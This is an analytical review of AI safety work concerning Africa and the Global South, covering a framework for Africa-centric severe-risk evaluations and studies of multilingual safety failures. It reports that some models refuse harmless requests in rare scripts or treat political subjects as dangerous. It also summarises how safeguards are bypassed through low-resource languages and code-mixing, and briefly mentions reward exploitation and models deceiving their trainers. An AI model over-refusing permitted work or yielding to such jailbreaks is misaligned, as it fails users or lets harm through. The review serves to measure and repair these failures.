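The three papers all argue that because AI will affect Africa, more Africans should study or govern it. This does not follow without another premise. Malaria kills mostly Africans, but chemists anywhere can develop a drug against it. They then need people who know the patients to test it in places where malaria is common. The argument therefore depends on which parts of AI safety can be done anywhere, like the chemistry, and which need people with local knowledge, like the trials.

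Encode Justice (2025) argues that rich countries should include the Global South in AI governance because doing so would make agreements more legitimate, bring in knowledge that rich countries lack and stop companies from exploiting countries with weak rules. Each of these reasons could serve as a premise for an African AI safety agenda. They are arguments from fairness, knowledge and influence respectively, and each calls for somewhat different people.

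The argument from fairness is that people who bear a risk should have a say in decisions about it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported broad agreement that leaving out most of the world's perspectives would let AI entrench global inequality. This is a strong argument for giving African countries votes and seats at negotiations, but a much weaker one for training researchers, because a machine learning graduate from Cape Town does not represent Kenyan call centre workers. A trade union official or a member of parliament would have a better claim to speak for them.

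Researchers still matter to fairness indirectly, because a delegate who can't tell whether a company's safety test is any good has little influence. So a country needs some experts of its own, or at least some it trusts, to advise the people who represent it.

The argument from knowledge, that people who know a place will notice risks others miss, more directly supports training researchers. For instance, credit-scoring software may reject a market trader who has no bank records but has repaid informal loans for twenty years. Someone who grew up around such markets would probably think to test for this. Segun and colleagues also cite Min'enhle Ncube's warning, from research on maternal health in Southern Africa, that AI tools could repeat biases because their data left out local practices and knowledge.

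However, local knowledge is not always enough. OpenAI reported the Ghanaian election accounts itself, and it could see how they were using ChatGPT. A researcher in Accra would have understood the politics better but could not have seen that activity. Knowledge also depends more on experience than on nationality. A foreigner who has worked in rural Mali for ten years may know far more about informal lending there than a lawyer from Nairobi. The argument from local knowledge also does not apply to risks that are much the same everywhere, such as a model that learns to deceive the people who train it.

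The argument from knowledge justifies training people for certain kinds of work, such as designing tests for local frauds or finding out how people use a model. It is also the easiest of the three arguments to check against what researchers in these regions have found.

The argument from influence is that Global South countries could change how companies develop and sell AI if they had experts to tell them what to demand. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) examines whether countries that do not build frontier AI can shape the rules on catastrophic risk. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* sets out an obvious objection. A small group of countries produces most of the leading technology, so perhaps only they need to coordinate, and a small group can agree more quickly.

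This objection is strongest for decisions about training frontier models. Companies could in theory escape strict laws by training in a country with weaker ones, but Africa has only about 2% of the world's data centres, so few could move their training there soon. The objection is weaker for decisions about how models are used. A company might sell a product in Lagos that European regulators had rejected, and an agreement among the major developer countries would not necessarily prevent this, so Nigeria would need inspectors who could recognise the danger.

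Wiaterek and colleagues add that countries that take part in international discussions can learn about risks that others would not otherwise share with them. Good research should help, because a country with its own test results has something to offer in return. Using those results to gain power over companies would be harder. If the African Union negotiated with companies jointly, it would need lawyers and diplomats at least as much as machine learning researchers, though the researchers would have to tell the negotiators which tests to ask for.

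## Testing for severe risks under African conditions

Local knowledge helps AI safety only if somebody can turn it into research, for instance by designing tests that outsiders would not think of. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) proposes a framework for how researchers could choose and design such tests. Five of its nine authors work at ILINA, and the others include Jonathan Shock and Chinasa Okolo. They did not test any AI models themselves.

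### Why a safe result may not travel

An evaluation shows how a model behaved under the conditions the evaluators chose. The problem of portability is that the same model may cause harm in a different way, or more harm, elsewhere.

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends the wrong drug once in every 100 cases. In a well-staffed hospital, doctors and pharmacists might catch 95% of those mistakes, so one patient in 2,000 would get the wrong drug. In a clinic, a single nurse who sees everyone might catch half of them, so one patient in 200 would. A developer who tested only the chatbot's answers would miss this tenfold difference in harm, because the chatbot is equally accurate in both places.

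Those numbers are invented, but Ireri and colleagues give real ones to show how much conditions differ. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization says universal care requires 4.45. The question is already a practical one, because in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

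Failures may also spread further where services depend heavily on each other and have little in reserve. If an AI system's mistake cuts power in a city with few backup generators, water pumps and hospital refrigerators may stop too.

The best evidence in the paper that portability matters is the global campaign to eradicate malaria, which the World Health Organization led from 1955 using much the same strategy everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health services were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. Controlling the disease might have been a better aim there.

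There is less evidence about AI itself. Ireri and colleagues show that conditions differ, which makes it reasonable to check whether a test result still holds in an African country, but they do not describe a model that passed its developer's tests and then caused severe harm in one. Some results probably do hold. For example, if a model can explain in English how to make a nerve agent, it can do so for a user in Nairobi as well as for one in London.

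The paper also considers the objection that African doctors have always learned from research done elsewhere. It answers that doctors adapt to the patients they see, whereas an AI system may not. This is plausible, though a clinic could give the system local treatment guidelines. An evaluation could test whether that would be enough.

### How much harm is severe?

Ireri and colleagues define a severe risk as one from frontier AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP.

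Ireri and colleagues based their death threshold partly on recent African atrocities. Attackers killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in Axum, Ethiopia, in 2020. Estimates for the Boko Haram attack on the Nigerian town of Baga range from 150 to 2,000 deaths in five days. At least 3,000 people died over five months after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election. Ireri and colleagues conclude that both hundreds of deaths within weeks and thousands over months should meet the threshold. However, their final recommended definition omits the smaller number, so a researcher using it would have to decide whether an attack like the one in Axum qualifies.

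The economic condition differs much more from what developers use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. Anthropic used almost the same definition in its 2023 policy, which it has since replaced with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

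Kenya's GDP was $135.9 billion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Kenya*. The different definitions compare as follows, taking "hundreds of billions" to mean at least $200 billion:

| Definition | People killed or badly hurt | Economic loss | Loss as a share of Kenya's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands | At least $200 billion | 147% |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 0.7% |
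| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | 0.7% |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | $6.8 billion in Kenya | 5% |

The American laws appear as Ireri and colleagues describe them. OpenAI's threshold is about 29 times their threshold for Kenya. Kenya could lose a year's output without reaching OpenAI's figure, which is a good reason to say that the figure doesn't account for countries of Kenya's size. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. A disaster that killed thousands of Kenyans would meet OpenAI's definition regardless of the economic damage. The disagreement is therefore about disasters that ruin an economy without killing many people, such as the collapse of a payment system.

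The threshold in the American laws also suits Kenya better than the 5% rule, because $1 billion is much lower than $6.8 billion. The same is true of any country with a GDP above $20 billion. In very large economies, the 5% rule would be weaker than OpenAI's threshold. Five per cent of Britain's GDP is about $180 billion, which is close to OpenAI's figure, but for a country with a GDP above $4 trillion, such as the United States, it would be more than $200 billion. Ireri and colleagues recommend that developers adopt relative thresholds. Developers should keep the dollar figure as well and use whichever threshold is lower.

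Exchange rates cause a smaller problem. Kenya's GDP fell from $114.4 billion in 2022 to $107.5 billion in 2023, which would have lowered the threshold to $5.4 billion. GDP then rose again, and the International Monetary Fund projects $147 billion for 2026, according to The Standard's *Economic Survey fails to explain reasons for Ruto's unmet targets*. The threshold would then be about $7.4 billion. Researchers could avoid some of this movement by measuring both losses and GDP in shillings.

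### Is the threshold too low for a small country?

Ireri and colleagues apply their rule to São Tomé and Príncipe, the African country with the lowest GDP. Its GDP was $802 million in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *General Profile*, so a loss of about $40 million would count as severe. OpenAI's threshold of $200 billion is about 5,000 times as high, and about 250 times the country's GDP.

A convincing false report of an epidemic could cost the country $40 million, enough to reach the threshold, if it kept slightly more than half of visitors away for a year. UNCTAD's figures imply that the country earned about $109 million from services sold abroad in 2024, including roughly $77 million from travel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, instead used fixed bands, under which a $40 million loss is only "substantial", while Kenya's $6.8 billion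 would be "severe".

The low threshold is reasonable for São Tomé's government. It amounts to about $170 per person in a country where output per person is $3,407, and the government has few other industries to fall back on. But a developer or an African institute with money for only one test would choose poorly if it treated this loss as equal to a $6.8 billion loss in Kenya. Ireri and colleagues accept that the exact percentage is debatable. They could keep a percentage threshold to define what is severe for a country, and use the number of people affected to decide which risk to test first.

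The definition adjusts for the size of a country's economy but not its population. This is defensible, because a given sum matters more to a poor country, while a death matters equally anywhere. But São Tomé has only about 235,000 people, so 2,000 deaths would be almost 1% of its population, and a disaster could devastate the country without meeting the main condition on deaths.

### From a danger to a disaster

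A threshold sets how bad the result must be, but not how it could come about. Ireri and colleagues divide the path to harm into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (the point where the two meet). They add two conditions. Amplification means frontier AI makes an existing danger bad enough to cross the threshold. Suddenness means the harm comes too fast for people and institutions to cope in the usual ways.

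One of their main concerns is that an armed group could use AI to incite mass violence, even where few people are online. Their remarks on this danger fit together as follows:

| Step | What researchers ask | Incitement to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What is the source of danger? | An armed group uses a model to write calls for violence that exploit local ethnic or political divisions |
| Vulnerability | What lets it do damage? | Old grievances, little fact-checking and authorities that cannot stop attacks |
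| Exposure | How does it reach people? | Radio, text messages and word of mouth |
| Amplification | Does AI push the harm over the threshold? | The group could not have produced enough effective messages without the model |
| Suddenness | Does the harm come quickly? | Attacks spread within days or weeks |
| Outcome | Is the harm large enough? | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries |

Amplification is the hardest step to establish. The killings in Axum, Baga and Côte d'Ivoire all happened without frontier AI, so armed groups evidently do not need it to kill on this scale. A researcher could ask some people to write messages with a model's help and others to write without it, then have local readers judge which messages were more persuasive. The researcher would learn whether the model helped the writers, but could not tell from this how many people would die.

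The condition also gives odd results if researchers apply it strictly. Suppose a conflict would have killed 600 people without AI, and AI raises the number to 2,500. The risk counts as severe because AI pushed the death toll over the threshold. If another conflict would have killed 5,000 people without AI, and AI raises the number to 8,000, the risk does not count because the death toll would have crossed the threshold anyway. Yet AI caused 3,000 extra deaths in the second conflict and 1,900 in the first. Researchers could solve this by counting only the additional deaths.

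The paper's definition of severe risk, which requires harm to be sudden, fits poorly with its own example of healthcare. Ireri and colleagues say that 1,000 deaths over a decade would be better described as an effect of AI on society than as a severe risk. Across 1,000 clinics, that would be one death per clinic every ten years, which might go unnoticed. But a medical chatbot poorly suited to local conditions would be expected to make scattered mistakes of this kind. A clinic system would more easily count as a severe risk if it failed everywhere at once, for example by mistaking the first cases of a dangerous outbreak for malaria. The paper's case for testing medical AI in African clinics therefore extends beyond its definition of severe risk.

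Ireri and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the framework. Researchers start from known disasters and ask how AI could make them worse, so they are unlikely to find a danger with no precedent.

### Four ways to choose what to test

Ireri and colleagues describe four methods of threat modelling, or tracing the steps to a harm, which can help researchers decide what to test.

Reference class forecasting starts with how often similar events have happened. If researchers found 40 comparable elections, and four had led to mass killing, they would begin with an estimate of 10% and then adjust it for any effect of AI. This discourages them from assuming everything will go well. But past elections provide little evidence about how large the adjustment should be, which is what an AI safety researcher most wants to know.

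In structured expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for probabilities and give more weight to those who do well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues suggest that AI experts, probably Western ones, estimate what models will be able to do, while African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts estimate the consequences. For example, AI experts might put the chance that a model can write effective incitement in a particular language at 50%. Conflict analysts might then give a 20% chance that an armed group would use it, and a 5% chance that mass killing would follow if it did. Multiplying the three gives a 0.5% chance of mass killing by this route.

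This works only if the experts have the same chain of events in mind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rating the same risk may have imagined different routes to the harm, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. Giving every expert the steps in the table above would reduce that problem. Dividing the work this way makes sense while African AI specialists are scarce, but training more of them should make it less necessary.

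In scenario planning, researchers describe several plausible futures and check whether a proposed response would work in each, without having to estimate how likely each future is. A plan to correct false rumours through a mobile app might work in a city with good internet access but do nothing in a district where people rely on the radio. Local residents can help write the scenarios, though the results are harder to compare than numerical estimates.

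System-theoretic process analysis treats safety as a matter of control. For example, an AI agent might manage part of an electricity network while an engineer in another city has the ability to stop it. If the internet connection fails, the engineer's command never arrives, and nobody is in control even though the agent and the engineer may both be doing what they should. Researchers look for such gaps and for designs that stay safe when people cannot intervene. Switching the agent off might not be safe if a hospital depends on the power it manages, so choosing the right design requires local knowledge.

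Ireri and colleagues match these methods to common African conditions:

| Condition | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| Little money | Start with past cases and simple scenarios, and study only the most serious risks in depth |
| Poor internet access | Trace how AI could affect people who never use it, and hold workshops offline |
| Few AI specialists | Combine outside technical estimates with local judgement |
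| Weak state institutions | Analyse who controls the system, and allow for the chance that officials will not act on a warning |
| Armed conflict | Combine several methods, and test for incitement, help with choosing targets, and help with obtaining biological or chemical materials |

Ireri and colleagues' advice on poor internet access is especially useful, because someone in London might assume that people without internet access are safe from AI. Their advice on weak institutions is harder to follow. Analysing a whole control system takes a lot of time and detailed knowledge of the system, and a country with weak institutions may have few people with either. For conflict, they recommend "hybrid threat modelling", which they take from an article by a security training company. They do not set out its steps, so a researcher would have to decide how to combine the methods.

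### Testing on a small budget

Researchers can use existing testing software. Ireri and colleagues recommend Inspect, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, and ControlArena, which the institute built with Redwood Research to test whether people can keep control of AI agents. A researcher can add tasks in local languages, or simulate a shortage of supplies, without rebuilding the rest of the test.

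The paper is less reliable on cost. It estimates that a project using 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that companies charge for), at $10 per million, could cost $6,000 a month. The correct figure is $500. The $6,000 may be a yearly cost given as a monthly one, since twelve months at $500 comes to $6,000. Input text, repeated runs and extra models would all add to the bill, but many more universities could afford the basic cost than the paper suggests.

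A tiered test can reduce the cost further. A small, cheap model checks every response, and a more expensive one checks only the difficult cases. If the small model costs a tenth as much per response and sends 10% of responses to the expensive one, the bill falls from $500 to about $100.

Automated judging could go badly wrong in African languages. In the joint test that Kenya joined, Swahili was among the languages in which automated judges scored AI agents least reliably. A small model with a poor grasp of a language might pass responses that contain the failures researchers are looking for, so fluent speakers should check a random sample of the responses it passed.

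Researchers can also run an open model on cheaper equipment by storing its parameters less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35 gigabytes instead of 140. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a suitable machine for a model this size costs between $4,500 and $9,000. The compressed model may behave slightly differently from the original, so researchers should confirm any important result on the full version.

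Where local data are scarce, Ireri and colleagues suggest using a frontier model to generate realistic African scenarios. This is quick, but a model with little information about a place will probably leave out what outsiders usually miss. Local people should at least correct the scenarios before anyone uses them.

Money for computing is still an obstacle. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough of it, but also report that Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours of chip time for its speech recognition study. Timing may be a harder problem. None of the African projects they examined had documented access to a model before its release, so any warning would have come after the developer had decided to release the model. Money alone would not change that, because developers would have to give African testers early access.

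### Does misalignment differ by region?

So far the danger has come mostly from people misusing AI or relying on it in fragile conditions. With misalignment, the danger comes from the system itself pursuing something its developers did not intend. Ireri and colleagues conclude that misalignment does not take a distinctively African form.

They consider three parts of how developers train a model:

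- The training method is the same everywhere. A model that learns to get high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London".
- The basic designs of models are also the same. Any of them can learn the wrong goal if that goal happened to match the right one during training.
- The data do differ, since people in different places speak different languages and live in different circumstances. But when a model fails because it meets something unlike its training data, the cause is a familiar one that can occur anywhere.

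They therefore expect African settings to expose failures that aren't specific to Africa more often than to create new kinds of failure. For example, a model might learn to refuse dangerous biological requests in English without learning the general rule, and then comply in a language that was rare in its training data. Tests in English would miss this fault even though it was already there.

Their reasoning about data is the weakest part of this argument. They say that African data are a subset of a universal human distribution because all people share the same basic needs and abilities. Even if so, this does not show that models trained on different subsets will fail in the same ways. The narrower claim that the underlying causes are the same is more convincing, and it is all they need for their conclusion.

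This conclusion considerably limits the case for regional research, because local knowledge gives no obvious advantage in studying why models deceive their trainers or how to read a model's goals from its internal workings. An African institute that wanted to work on these problems would have to justify doing so by the quality of its researchers or the lower cost of employing them, as the organisers of the Cape Town fellowship did.

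The remaining work is to find where general failures appear and how much damage they would do. A researcher in California may have a theory of why safety training fails in unfamiliar settings, but she needs unfamiliar settings to test it. She could translate her questions into Swahili from home, but it would be much harder for her to know how a Kenyan fraudster would phrase a request or which false rumour people in a particular town would believe. Regional researchers can also check whether a proposed solution is as general as its inventor thinks. They would be contributing to the same science as researchers elsewhere, with evidence that others would struggle to collect.

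### Has anyone run these tests?

Nobody seems to have published a test that follows the whole framework, from a local hazard to a loss above the threshold. Adan and colleagues found no joint test by the international network after July 2025. Their survey of African projects stopped at the end of 2025, two months before the paper appeared, so it doesn't cover later work.

Some work that predates the framework covers part of the path. Darlington Akogo's experiment with an agent that designed toxic substances, which Research ICT Africa described in 2025, concerned a severe hazard, but the description does not address how such a substance would spread or how health services would cope. Kenya's tasks on fraud and phishing tested for crimes whose damage would usually fall far below 5% of GDP.

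More recent projects have focused on language. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, supported by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, collects 4,216 verified attempts to make models misbehave, and *LSR* (2026) and *AfriGuard* (2026) test safeguards in African languages. These projects can show that a model gives a harmful answer, but not that the answer would lead to thousands of deaths.

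African governments may not ask for the missing work soon. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of the continent's AI policies, found that the policies cover safety unevenly and focus overwhelmingly on near-term concerns. A small group could still start by studying how much a model would help an armed group incite violence in one country. It could take harmful requests from an existing benchmark, ask local conflict analysts which ones an armed group would find useful, and compare messages written with and without a model. The group should keep the most dangerous messages private, but could publish its method and its estimate of how much the model helped.

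## Safety failures across languages and cultures

Models that refuse a harmful request in English sometimes comply with it in Swahili, Bengali or Japanese. This problem is narrower than the severe harms that concern Ireri and colleagues, but the evidence for it is much stronger. Researchers can measure it fairly easily by giving a model the same harmful requests in several languages and counting how often it complies.

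*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that in 2023 tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, researchers got past the model's safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, and less than 15% of the time in languages with plenty of it. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results matter mainly as the start of the research.

A model can fail people who do not use English by giving harmful answers, refusing harmless requests, or producing something offensive that its developers would not recognise as offensive.

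### Harmful answers

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that anyone can download, using the same 75 prompts in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 prompts in the other languages. If the true rates were equal, a result like this would occur by chance only about once in 770 tries.

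The government institutes' multilingual joint test, which Kenya joined, was much larger. Vij and colleagues gave two open models up to 700 prompts in each of ten languages, and people judged the answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The judges found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against the attempts to trick the models. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan's also ran separate tests in Japanese.

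Many people also mix languages within a sentence, as Hindi and English speakers often do in India. This is called code-mixing. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises several studies by the same researchers, including one on code-mixing. In some Arabic and Hindi cases, more than 90% of harmful requests succeeded. Safeguards also failed on mixed text that ordinary users had written.

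The main comparisons are these:

| Model | Language | Failures in English | Failures in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tagalog | 0 of 75 | 5 of 75 (6.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 (10.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bengali | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 (10.7%) |
| Joint test, one model (tricks only) | Japanese | 26.3% | 63.7% |
| Joint test, the other model (tricks only) | Japanese | 23% | 33% |
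| Models in the code-mixing study | Mixed languages | About 9% | About 69% |

The studies used different prompts and models, so figures are comparable within a row but not between studies. The problem also occurs in Japan, a rich country with a large AI industry, so it is not confined to poor countries or rare languages. Korean testers found much the same. In 98 cases a trick worked only in Korean, and in 29 only in English.

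On privacy, both models gave fewer acceptable answers in English than in several other languages. The model can also matter more than the language. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so a Kenyan hospital or bank could avoid many failures by comparing models before buying one.

All these rates depend on who grades the answers. Researchers often use another AI model as the judge because it is fast and cheap. In the joint test, the judge's grades differed from human grades on about 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, they differed because an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge's grade reflected only the warning.

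The Japanese team's reviewers found 111 unacceptable answers among 800 from the two models, and the machine judge had passed more than half of them (59). The Llama study used a small machine judge and machine translation, so its rates could also be wrong. It is hard to guess whether they are too high or too low, because the joint test's judge also marked some safe answers in Swahili as unsafe.

### Why safeguards weaken outside English

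Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, some of it in languages other than English, and then train it to refuse harmful requests. This safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful that have plenty of text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Safety training can therefore leave a weakness in a language such as Twi, and the benchmarks can miss it.

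*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines how models internally process harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, the prompts produced less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English.

The models apparently still understood what the prompts were about. Their internal representations of literal translations and culturally adapted versions were nearly the same, with a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the ideas but do not connect them to their safeguards. This is plausible, though a model could represent two Twi prompts similarly without understanding either as well as it would in English. Developers also cannot infer from a weak internal signal how often a model will give a harmful answer.

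Code-mixing seems to work somewhat differently. Banerjee and colleagues found that a model's attention shifted from words such as "violence" to harmless parts of the sentence, so the dangerous words had less influence on the answer.

Companies also put separate filters around their models to block dangerous requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether the failures outside English come from the models, the filters or both. Until developers test the two separately, they may spend money retraining a model when the problem is in the filter.

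### Harmless requests refused

A model can give fewer harmful answers in a language by refusing more requests, but it may then refuse harmless ones too. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people. Some models refused harmless prompts in scripts that are rare in their training data, and some were too quick to treat political subjects as dangerous. Others gave unsafe answers.

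If a nurse asks in her own language which common medicines could poison a child, a model might refuse because it recognises only the word for poison, even though it would answer the same question in English. An evaluation that counts only harmful answers would record this refusal as a success, so researchers also need to include harmless questions.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report only 12.8% agreement between languages, but this figure may overstate the inconsistency. If it means that all twelve versions of a prompt had to receive the same verdict, even a fairly steady model would score low. A model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, would give that verdict in all twelve only about 12% of the time. The variation in safe answers, which exceeded 17% between languages, is easier to interpret.

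Machine judges can miscount refusals too. In the joint test, one Swahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge recorded it as a non-refusal, a mistake any Swahili speaker would have caught.

### Harms that outsiders miss

The hardest failures to count are those that graders don't notice. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a red-teaming exercise to look for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. It brought 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to Singapore, and another 308 people took part online. Participants behaved like ordinary users instead of trying to trick the models.

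One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would see that the model had given the Chinese, Indian and Malay characters the vices that local stereotypes assign to them, but many readers in London would see only three plausible local names.

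Slurs can be just as hard to spot. The Thai experts listed "jeak", a derogatory word for people of Chinese descent that most English speakers wouldn't recognize. They also gave a model a false, insulting explanation of a Thai idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. A grader would miss the error without knowing that the idiom often describes someone with skill and experience.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these results for the experts who came to Singapore:

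| Language of the test | Answers that participants flagged | Confirmed by graders as biased | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

These are shares of the answers that participants had picked out, so they do not mean that two-thirds of everything the models wrote in Thai or Malay was biased. Participants may have been better at finding bias in their own languages. Part of the 18-point gap may also come from differences between the graders rather than the models. People linked to IMDA graded the English answers, while each country supplied a grader for its own language. A Singaporean grader might reject a complaint about a Korean stereotype that a Korean grader would accept. IMDA treats the results as indicative.

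Even so, the exercise found 1,335 confirmed examples in half a day, and 86% of them took a single prompt. The participants knew which prejudices to test for because they had first spent two workshops listing the ones they expected to find. Indian participants added caste and Vietnamese participants added prejudice against the young, two categories that a bias test designed for the United States would probably have left out.

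### Moderation in Arabic and in Ethiopia

Social media companies use software to find harmful posts among a huge number of harmless ones. The software can fail people in two ways, because it can silence them by removing harmless posts or leave them unprotected by missing harmful ones. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors happen because the software judges a post by its words and not by what the writer is doing with them. They cite an earlier English-language test that included harmless posts in which people used a slur for their own group with pride or affection. Four systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these posts correctly.

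Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current AI moderation models, in eleven languages. Each system had to separate hateful posts from harmless ones that looked similar. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but their performance stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

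Segun and colleagues give a more famous figure for the region, a 77% error rate for Meta's software, but they are repeating it, not reporting their own measurement. The figure also covers only the posts that the software flagged. Suppose 50 posts out of 10,000 broke the rules, and the software caught 45 of them but also flagged 150 harmless ones. Then 77% of its flags would be wrong, although it had classified more than 98% of the posts correctly. The 150 people wrongly flagged would still be harmed, but without the original data, the figure is poor evidence of how well the software handled Arabic. The results from Sabadin and colleagues are a better guide.

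In northern Ethiopia, the main complaint was that Meta removed too little content. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report, which found that Meta failed to moderate posts against Tigrayans and that its algorithms spread them. Because Amnesty was investigating a conflict, its report is strong evidence that moderation failed but contains no error rate to compare with the others.

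More data in local languages would help with both problems. For the AfriHate project, native speakers familiar with the local culture labelled hateful and abusive posts in fifteen African languages. Models recognised the abuse much better in some languages than in others, which a single average for "African languages" would have hidden.

### Repairing a small part of a model

Retraining a large model in every language would cost far more than most universities can afford. Banerjee and colleagues describe a cheaper repair called Soteria, which targets attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which words influence one another. The researchers identify the heads that contribute most to harmful answers in a given language and adjust only those, which changes about 3% of the model's parameters, or roughly 240 million in a model with eight billion.

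In tests on 3,150 prompts across ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the Soteria repair improved safety in every language and preserved the models' general abilities. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that Soteria also reduced unsafe answers on a different set of prompts, including those in Telugu and Tamil.

A related fix for code-mixed text has a clearer measured benefit. It detects when the model's attention has moved away from the dangerous words and shifts it back, which recovered about 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing. Applied to the average rates, this would cut the share of harmful requests that succeed from 69% to about 21%, still more than twice the English rate.

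These methods suit researchers with little money, provided they have access to the model's weights. A university in India can adjust Llama but not the model behind ChatGPT, which only OpenAI can adjust. Developers also cannot assume that a correction made in English will work in other languages. When researchers edited facts in English, the changes often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

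### How far the gap has closed

The gap has probably narrowed, at least in the languages that researchers test. The 9.3% failure rate for Llama-3.1-8B outside English is far below the 79% for GPT-4 in 2023, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* treats the lower rate as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the two studies used different prompts, languages and graders, so the difference between their results doesn't measure a trend. A developer could measure one by running the same prompts on each of its models.

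The models in these tests are also older and smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which may do better. In the moderation tests, however, the gap between the best- and worst-served languages was wider for more capable systems, because performance rose in most languages but hardly moved in Arabic and romanised Hindi. A company that reported only its average across languages would appear to be solving the problem even as this gap widened.

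Singapore repeated its exercise with a new subject in January 2026 and still found problems. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked private data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that what worked in English did not always work in regional languages.

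### Could developers fix this alone?

Developers could do much of this work. They have the models, computing power and money to translate their safety data, and recent moderation models reportedly already cover 17 and 119 languages, largely through such translation. Developers can also hire native speakers without opening an office in every country. The joint test covered Farsi and Telugu, although neither Iran nor India took part, because the institutes had fluent speakers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri studied South Asian languages while working for Oracle's American business.

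Translating English safety tests works best when the harm is the same everywhere. A request for help with a nerve agent is dangerous in any language, so a good translation will catch most of the failures. It will miss the prejudice behind the three prisoners' names, because the English test never included it. The Frontier Model Forum agrees and recommends having native speakers write tests from scratch. Its view carries some weight because its members would save money if translation were enough.

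Speaking the language is not always enough either. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer tested for misuse under those rules, a problem that a team in Hong Kong would have avoided.

Testing models on the most dangerous subjects also requires expertise in those subjects. According to the Frontier Model Forum, someone who tests whether a model will help with biological weapons in Hindi should understand both Hindi and biology, and few people have both skills. The Forum wants more investment in training such people, similar to what the fellowships in Africa and Asia offer. But it also warns that export controls and secrecy may limit who can see the test questions, so a Kenyan biologist, for example, could complete the training and still be unable to do the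 work.

The need for fellowships is less obvious for cultural harms. Most of the people who found 1,335 biased answers in Singapore were experts in language and culture, not AI, and their graders had half a day of training. A developer could pay similar people for a week before each new release. This is strong evidence for involving people from the region, but weaker evidence for training them as AI safety researchers.

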